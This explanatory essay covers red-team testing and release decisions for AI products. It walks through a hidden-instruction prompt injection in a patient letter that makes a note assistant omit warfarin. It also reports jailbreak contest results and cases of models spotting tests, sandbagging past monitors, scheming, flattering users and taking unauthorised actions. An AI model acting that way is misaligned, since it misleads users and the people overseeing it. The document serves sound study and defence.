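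*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes an experiment in which a false style guide told a model to write as a "Reassuring Discharge Librarian" who never lists diagnoses or medications. This kind of attack doesn't require the attacker to defeat the model's own defences first. As *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains, it is enough to put the instructions where the software will read them and the user won't look.

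The vendor begins by reproducing the failure. For its Copilot bug bounty, Microsoft accepts only flaws that occur on the latest, fully patched version, and asks for clear steps that its engineers can follow. One of the vendor's engineers, who had no part in the discovery, runs 100 letters with the hidden paragraph and the same 100 without it. The warfarin is missing from 30 drafts in the first group and two in the second. The attack accounts for most of the omissions, but the assistant also sometimes drops a medicine without an attack. The vendor should record this as a separate finding, and it may be the more urgent one.

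The next step is to rate severity. Microsoft's guide rates a prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or to take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating is Important. Neither description fits here, because the assistant can't send data or place orders. The danger is that a doctor who trusts the note will prescribe a painkiller that causes internal bleeding. The vendor therefore needs a clinical scale as well as a security one, and its medical director rates the finding high.

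Likelihood is more of a guess. The attacker needs only a way to get a letter to the hospital, but few people have a reason to harm a patient this way, and the doctor may notice the omission. The director settles on "unlikely". She would worry more if the assistant could edit the patient's medication list directly, since the error could then enter the record before any doctor saw it.

The vendor rents its model and can't retrain it, so it looks for a fix elsewhere in the product. One option is a detector such as *PhantomLint* (2025), which searches documents for instructions that software can read but people can't see. In an evaluation on 3,402 PDF and web documents, its false-alarm rate was about 0.09%. Another option is a simple program that compares the medicines named in the letter with those in the draft and warns the doctor if the draft omits any. The vendor chooses both, partly because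 the warning also catches omissions not caused by an attack.

The red team then tries again with the original letters and new variations. Some variations put the instruction in plain view, since a detector of hidden text would miss it. The testers also run ordinary letters to check that the fix hasn't broken anything. Standard fixes can make matters worse. When Lee and colleagues told models to put the system's instructions above anything in a document, the share of answers with at least moderate harm fell from 53.1% to 45.3% for Qwen-2.5-72B but rose from 57.8% to 75.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the vendor's case, the hidden paragraph now fails in all 300 attempts. A visible instruction still removes the warfarin from six of 300 drafts, and the warning appears each time.

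The letters now go into a regression test, a collection of past failures that the vendor reruns automatically whenever it changes the product or the developer updates the model. Anthropic keeps a similar library for its browser assistant and adds each new attack that succeeds against a current model, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Such tests can become too easy, and Anthropic retired one after its newer models blocked every attack. It then tried stronger attacks from professional red teamers, which succeeded against one of the same models, Claude Opus 5, 3.8% of the time before additional safeguards. Anthropic has also found that human researchers are consistently better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks, so the vendor can't rely on the regression test alone.

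Finally, the medical director decides whether to launch the letter-reading feature everywhere, limit it to a few clinics or leave it out for now. If she launches it, she accepts the residual risk in writing. Her statement should name the version, the six failures in 300, her reasons for tolerating them and the date of her next review. It should also list the conditions her decision depends on, such as keeping the warning on and not letting the assistant change records. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar document for Claude 4, in which Anthropic explained why it considered the residual risk low enough and what it had to continue doing to keep the safeguards effective.

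### Releasing in stages

A limited launch can also produce information that laboratory tests can't. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers starting with a small group under close monitoring and adding users as they learn whether the safeguards work.

Anthropic weighed red-team findings case by case for its browser assistant, which can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that in 123 prompt injection tests, run no later than August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Both figures are for a mode in which Claude acts without asking for approval at each step. Anthropic decided against a general launch and began with 1,000 users. It blocked financial sites and some other risky categories of site, had Claude ask before actions such as purchases, and advised users to keep it away from medical information.

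The general launch came in 2026. With the full safeguards on, the newer attacks failed against Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 but succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5. Anthropic's staff checked those successes by hand, judged them all low severity and launched while still working on fixes. A limit of zero successful attacks would have kept Fable 5 out of the browser. The 0.3% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 11.2%, because the attacks and the models had changed.

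The hospital could begin with a read-only trial. The assistant would read letters and draft notes, but doctors would still write their own, and staff would compare the two without putting the drafts in patients' records. Two clinics might then start using the assistant's notes, with a doctor approving each one. Goh and colleagues likewise recommend that hospitals first use language models for clearly bounded tasks, with only the access each task requires. Such a trial is much better at revealing everyday mistakes than deliberate attacks, because a few hundred consultations may not include a single malicious letter.

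Before each stage, the vendor and the hospital should agree on rollback conditions, the events that would make them switch off a feature or return to an earlier version. One might be a single confirmed case where a medicine was missing and no warning appeared. Majumdar and colleagues recommend testing the rollback, so that a product loses some functions instead of failing completely. For example, if the vendor turns off letter reading, doctors should still be able to dictate notes.

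### Whether judgement can excuse any finding

Critics would say that the warfarin example proves their point. At every step, the director had a plausible reason to tolerate the failure, since attackers are rare, doctors check their notes, and a warning appears on the screen. She could say much the same about almost any finding, and her employer wants to launch. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Willison (2025) called the 11.2% in Anthropic's pilot "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine when releasing such a tool would be wise without completely reliable protection. Even Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, conclude that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Months after their paper,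 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users, although some testers had felt that something was off.

Defenders of judgement reply that fixed limits also leave plenty of room for excuses. A vendor can meet a limit of one success in 100 by choosing easy attacks, or by counting only severe harm, which would lower the rate from 59.4% to 1.6% for the model that Lee and colleagues tested. Somebody has to make these choices, and a written decision at least lets others challenge them. The vendor can also make excuses harder to find by having someone outside the sales team rate severity before anyone discusses the launch date. Rollback conditions help as well, but defenders who rely on them partly concede the critics' point, since a rollback condition is itself a limit fixed in advance.

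The reply is convincing for failures that nobody foresaw, such as the imitated voices, and for those that people can't sensibly count. It is much weaker for a missing allergy or medicine, because the vendor knows about that harm before testing begins and can measure it. Someone who favours judgement could accept a fixed limit for these cases and still let the medical director hold back a product that meets it. The director would lose only the power to launch a product that doesn't meet the limit.

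## How much a red-team result can show about a launch

A fixed limit can decide a launch only if a test can show whether the product meets it. In the vendor's first test of the allergy attack, 14 of 200 attempts succeeded. The true success rate therefore probably lies between about 4% and 11%, clearly above the limit of one in 100. In the second test, one of 200 attempts succeeded, which is half the permitted rate. The vendor passed its own test, but this result doesn't show that the product meets the limit, because a product with a true rate of 2.3% would do at least that well about one time in 20.

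People who want fixed limits and people who prefer judgement disagree first about whether red-team results are exact enough to base a launch decision on. The answer depends mostly on how rare the failure is and how hard the attackers try.

### What 300 clean attempts show

The simplest case is a test in which no attack succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that remains plausible after such a result is the one that makes this probability 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, all n attempts would fail less than one time in 20.

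The hidden paragraph about warfarin failed in all 300 of the vendor's attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as 1%. The evidence for the warning on the doctor's screen is much weaker. The warning appeared in all six drafts from which a visible instruction had removed the warfarin. Six trials are too few for the rule of three, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39% for the warning's failure rate. The medical director accepted the residual risk largely because of that warning. The vendor could test it properly by deleting medicines from several hundred drafts and counting how often no warning appears.

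*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to public safety tests. The last column below uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts.

| True success rate | Clean attempts needed to rule it out | Chance that 520 attempts come out clean anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
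| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur concludes that ordinary tests work for common failures but not for very rare ones. A clean run of 520 prompts is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. If 100,000 trials is the most anyone can run, as Kaur assumes, no clean result can rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. Nobody has good figures for how often models give real help with biological weapons, so such failures might be common enough for ordinary tests to detect, or too rare.

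Showing that one version is safer than another can take even more attempts. A developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The allergy test needed far fewer because the fix had a large effect.

All these figures assume independent attempts, but the vendor's 300 letters probably weren't independent, because a tester would more likely write a few hidden paragraphs and vary the details. Suppose there were 12 paragraphs with 25 letters each, and results for the same paragraph had a correlation of only 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of 88 independent attempts and raises the upper limit from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

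The upper limit also applies only to the kind of attack tested. Three hundred failed attacks using hidden text don't establish a limit for attacks that use visible instructions, as the vendor found when it tried one.

### Attackers who try again

An attack success rate usually describes one attempt, but an attacker can make many. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A product that just meets a limit of one success per 100 attempts therefore gives little protection against someone who can make 200.

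In practice, the success rate can rise more slowly than this formula predicts. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection attacks against the model while it operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 86% after ten. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, so developers have to measure success over many attempts rather than calculate it from the first-attempt rate. With safeguards, attacks still succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time.

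Real attackers also learn from their failures. Someone who sees how the assistant handled one letter can change the next, so the tenth attempt may be far more dangerous than the first. Once an attack works, other people can copy it, and the vendor can no longer learn much about its risk from the thousands of earlier failures.

Kaur counts an expert's entire campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 attempts, because each attempt depends on the ones before. A consultant who spends a week trying and failing to break the assistant has therefore produced one clean result, and the rule of three can't give a useful bound on the failure rate from one result.

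One campaign can still be informative if the attackers are good. In Kaur's illustration, a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If that team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

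It is hard to know whether the team is that capable. Kaur recommends first testing the team on a model with a known weakness. The vendor could give its testers the assistant from before and after the warfarin fix, without telling them which version is which. If they can't break the old version, their failure to break the new one means very little.

### What attackers achieved in 2025 and 2026

Public competitions attract more attackers than most companies could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to violate set policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. All 22 models failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. In further tests with a selection of the attacks, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours after one query, and most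 approached 100% within ten queries.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

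Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though only 0.5% of attacks on it succeeded, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The 44 attacks selected from those that had beaten Opus 4.5 were unusually powerful, working 44% to 81% of the time against the other models.

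The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but they couldn't continue the attack after the model replied. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as a measure of how often successful attacks occur in ordinary use. Some of the researchers worked for developers whose models were in the contest, although participants saw the models only under random names.

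Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks can fail once attackers adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a previously reported attack success rate of 0%. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

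The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. Safeguards had nevertheless improved. The institute often measures how long an expert needs to break a model's safeguards. For protections against biological misuse, that time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

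Such progress can be limited to one kind of danger. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, contrasts five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that reports only the five hours would mislead the hospital about everything else.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested models from four developers against the same 1,500 attacks. Of these, 1,000 were random combinations of known techniques, and an experienced red teamer designed the other 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, 63 of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red teamer's combinations succeeded much more often,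 with 385 universal jailbreaks against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 was a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

This shows a real difference between the models, but many attacks could remain undiscovered despite the two clean results. The random combinations came from a pool of more than 100 million. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a success rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 300,000 working combinations in the pool. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because they cost too much to run at that scale.

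That omission may explain why two results for GPT-5.5 appear to conflict. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the model, but The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed one against its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the institute's test, so it may instead have fixed the weakness before Timm and colleagues began. Either way, a hospital that read only one of these results would have a poor idea of the model's security.

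### Why two developers' figures may not be comparable

Attack success rates in different system cards often can't be compared directly, because the tests behind them measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports jailbreak tests on the main model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the live product. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results with and without safeguards. Independent testers use still other methods.

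| Test | What the testers attacked | Measure of effort | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks over several turns (OpenAI) | The model without the live product's safeguards | Number of attempts | Whether the model withstood every attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection (from VentureBeat) | The model with and without safeguards | Number of attempts, up to 200 | Whether any attempt succeeded |
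| Competition run by Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, most with extended reasoning off | All attempts by all participants | Share of attempts that succeeded |
| Leaderboard by Timm and colleagues | Models as customers reach them through the developer's service | Number of attacks and cost in dollars | Attacks that worked on more than 75% of requests in a field |
| Jailbreak tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Each system's misuse safeguards | Hours of expert work | Time taken to find a universal jailbreak |

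The number of attempts can affect the success rate more than the quality of the attack does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, and the older one had one. In a separate experiment, researchers set Llama 2 7B Chat to vary its answers widely and gave it each harmful request 50 times, with no jailbreak. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests.

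The same data can produce two very different success rates. Participants in the prompt injection contest could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure and state that they divided by all attempts, but a developer rushing to publish might not say which total it used.

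Results also depend on how responses are graded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of grading the same responses. The choice of grader and pass mark changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against human judgements on 600 attempts. The graders missed 23.6% of the successful attacks overall and a third of those in biology.

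A grader that is equally accurate on two models can still report different failure rates for them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two models each fail half the time and a grader is right about 80% of the responses from both. The grader raises more false alarms with the first model and misses more failures with the second, so it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%. A buyer comparing those rates would wrongly conclude that the second model is clearly better.

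Developers also have an interest in what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic may well be right, but an independent grader would be better placed to decide.

Comparisons over time have the same problems. All 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in the June 2026 card, adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 2.09% of the time against the later Opus 4.8 and 0.41% of the time against Fable 5. Newer models may have become easier to attack, or Anthropic may have used stronger attacks. OpenAI advises readers not to compare its new results directly with scores from older cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change.

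What a number is said to measure can also change as people repeat it. VentureBeat's comparison of system cards gives Opus 4.5's 4.7% first as its success rate in coding and later as its score on a general benchmark for agents. The hospital would do better to rely on one tester who has run the same attacks on the competing products, with the same number of attempts and the same grader.

### Tests that models recognise, and products that change afterwards

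A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. VentureBeat reports that METR found GPT-5 could sometimes identify the exact evaluation it was in. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described an agent in an isolated test environment that worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite the institute's precautions.

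A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities. Models can do this when instructed, but there is little sign so far that they do it unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Anthropic also found no sandbagging when it monitored its 5.1 models. These searches can find only what the monitors can detect, and OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to evade the monitors.

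If a model detects signs that it is being tested, a clean result is less reliable evidence than a failure. The model may have behaved well only because of those signs, but leaving out the warfarin is a real failure either way. The vendor can reduce the problem by making its test letters look like a clinic's normal post and mixing them with routine ones.

Even a perfect test applies only to the version tested. After the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, according to The Decoder. For GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more computing power per answer, OpenAI generally relied on the GPT-5.5 results and tested Pro separately only where it thought the difference might matter. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but Pro customers should know about it.

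Products also change after launch, sometimes within days, so a red-team result can quickly go out of date. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's help with advanced AI development without telling the user, then dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after an angry public reaction. VentureBeat cites outside tests in which the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 fell from 89% to below 1% within two weeks as OpenAI patched it.

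A fix may not reach every customer. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. According to the system card, changes to the standing instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, largely fixed the problem. The note-writing vendor rents its model directly and writes its own instructions, so it shouldn't assume its product has the fix. If the assistant will summarise psychiatric consultations, the vendor needs to test for this problem itself.

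### Which decisions each result can support

A reproduced finding proves that a particular version can fail in a particular way. This is enough to justify a fix and a regression test, and to stop a launch if the vendor has promised that the failure will never happen or if a single case would be intolerable. The finding doesn't show how many patients the failure would harm, because that also depends on how often people attack the assistant and whether doctors catch the mistakes.

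Reproducing a failure is essential because a model's answers vary. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An attack that works only half the time is still a finding, but the vendor needs to know its success rate before it can tell whether a fix has helped.

A clean result can support a launch when the failure would be fairly common, the attacks are varied, and the version tested is the one customers will receive. The vendor's limit of one success in 100 attempts meets the first condition. To show with 95% confidence that the allergy attack is below that limit, the vendor would need 299 independent attempts with no successes, or about 473 with no more than one. It should choose one of these tests before starting, because if it keeps adding attempts until it passes, it will eventually pass by luck. A small company can run this many attempts, so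 supporters of fixed limits have the better argument here.

Red-team results are weaker evidence about rare disasters. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe launch is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator would need 915 trials without a failure before treating the failure rate as 0.5% rather than 1%. Choosing 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 10,000 would take 92,097 such trials, and each trial must still resemble what a determined attacker would do.

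For such dangers, it makes more sense to set the limit by effort, as METR does when it asks for thousands of hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. An expert's failure to break the safeguards in that time is useful evidence that most attackers would fail too, though it doesn't give a probability of disaster. Someone still has to judge whether the testers were good enough, and whether monitoring, identity checks and limited access would contain an attack they missed. People who prefer case-by-case decisions are right that an attack success rate can't replace that judgement.

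The hospital can apply the same reasoning to the vendor's results. It should ask how many independent attempts the testers made, which version they attacked, who graded the responses and what has changed since. A clean result in the developer's system card may help the hospital choose between models, if the same tester examined them all, but it can't show that the finished assistant handles a cardiologist's letter safely. If the vendor later moves to a new model, it has to run the test again, because the old 299 clean attempts no longer count towards the limit.

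## Who can stop a launch, and when findings have done so

Even a clear test result won't stop a launch unless someone with the power to stop it acts. In the warfarin example, that person is the vendor's medical director. The testers can only report to her, and the hospital may never hear about the finding. Large developers work similarly, which leads to a second disagreement about release gates. Some people think a developer can enforce its own gate, whether that is a fixed limit or an executive's judgement. Others think the pressure to launch is too strong, and that somebody outside the company needs the power to block a release.

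### Warnings that did not stop a launch

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI found that it also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained why it had released the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small share of ChatGPT users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so the people deciding had to weigh a few testers' unease against favourable numbers. They chose to launch, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's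 personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the user trials look good.

A fixed limit wouldn't have caught this failure, because nobody had set one for flattery. The people with discretion over the launch decided to go ahead, even though judgement is supposed to be better than fixed limits at catching such problems. It took public complaints to reverse the decision.

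Testers sometimes have too little time to develop concerns. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting only days to test OpenAI's latest models, compared with several months in the past. One tester of GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation can plausibly speed up tests for known failures, but people still need time to discover new ones.

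Other launches came before the developer had published any safety results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The next month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card about six weeks later. The companies may still have tested these models before release, but customers who built products on them in the first weeks had no way to check.

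### Launches that developers changed or delayed

Findings have also led developers to add safeguards or wait. In May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with help from Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons, so it launched Opus 4 on 22 May with stricter safeguards. These included misuse classifiers and, to make the model harder to steal, limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold it.

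Supporters of fixed limits can count this as a partial success. The threshold led to stricter safeguards, but Anthropic had loosened its security standard shortly before the launch.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic, which was free to decide how to respond, kept working on the model and judged that the final version had the problem to a lesser degree.

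In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic at first made it available only to a small group of companies and research partners, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this restriction, so a company that followed only its written rules could have launched the model to everyone. This is a good argument for allowing judgement in launch decisions, at least when the person deciding is willing to give up sales.

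Events during training have also led to pauses in development. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI.

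On 30 November 2026, Amodei used his essay on pacing AI development to announce a further delay. Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) incorrectly describes this as a delay to a public release. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the start will move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He wanted better security for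 the company's models and more time to improve their alignment.

The same essay describes two decisions that are closer to a release gate. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches, because it found that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed. It had also limited its own staff's use of a new model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the launch delays were long enough, because Anthropic publishes no pass mark for its classifiers.

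These delays are evidence that developers sometimes hold back their own launches. But the public record is biased, because companies announce delays that make them look careful and have no reason to announce that an executive overruled a finding. The GPT-4o testers' unease became public only because the launch went badly.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In the clearest case of an outsider stopping a model, the US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended three days after its launch. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on 9 June 2026, together with the more powerful Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the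 launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. Finding no universal jailbreak is the standard that METR's template sets for biological weapons.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave administration officials a report on how it had got past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) says officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos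 5 access* (2026).

Anthropic disputed the severity of the finding. The directive gave no details, so the company relied on what officials told it and on a report it believed had prompted the order. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, it said, the model identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling products over such findings across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

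Officials gave a different account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), accusing Anthropic of failing to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity and of not taking the matter seriously. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites reports of concern about unauthorised Chinese access. Accounts conflict on whether the government had accepted the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials knew about the planned release and didn't object, but the Miami Herald cites another Axios report that the administration had tried to prevent it.

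The administration then said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz called this impossible, because a model that is good at writing secure code can also find weaknesses in code. Anthropic could block requests to find weaknesses only by removing much of Fable's ability to program. Mythos 5 came back first, for a group of US organisations with government approval. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

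According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known US use of export controls of this kind. It showed that a government can stop a model within hours. But the note-writing vendor's response to the warfarin attack was a better way to handle a red-team finding. The government acted on a finding it hadn't explained in writing, and no published standard defined how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify stopping a model. Anthropic described the finding as minor, but it is an interested party, and outsiders can't tell who was right without the report.

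The order also affected users further down the supply chain. If the note-writing assistant had run on Fable, the hospital would have lost it on a Friday afternoon without warning. A sensible rollback plan therefore includes a second model that the vendor has already tested with the same letters and recordings.

### What outside testers can do

An outside tester needs access to the right version of a model, time to attack it, and permission to publish, but these don't necessarily give the tester the power to stop a launch.

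| Outsider | Access before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's, since October 2026 | None; Anthropic decides |
| US government | Up to 30 days with the most capable models, if the developer agrees | None under the voluntary framework, though it used export controls against Fable 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with each developer | None |
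| European Commission | A safety report from developers that follow the EU's code of practice | Can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act |

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team unusually deep, employee-like access. METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess.

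That exception mattered a great deal in METR's first major report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's only firm promise to delay a model depends largely on this question, so an outside answer is valuable. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it might help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it means.

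Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models and test safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose than a nonprofit would from a report that frightens customers, though its tests may still be excellent.

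In the United States, government testing of AI models before release is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order calls for a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model exceeds a classified threshold, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" receive it. Developers can refuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, do the assessment and that government agencies make the final decision.

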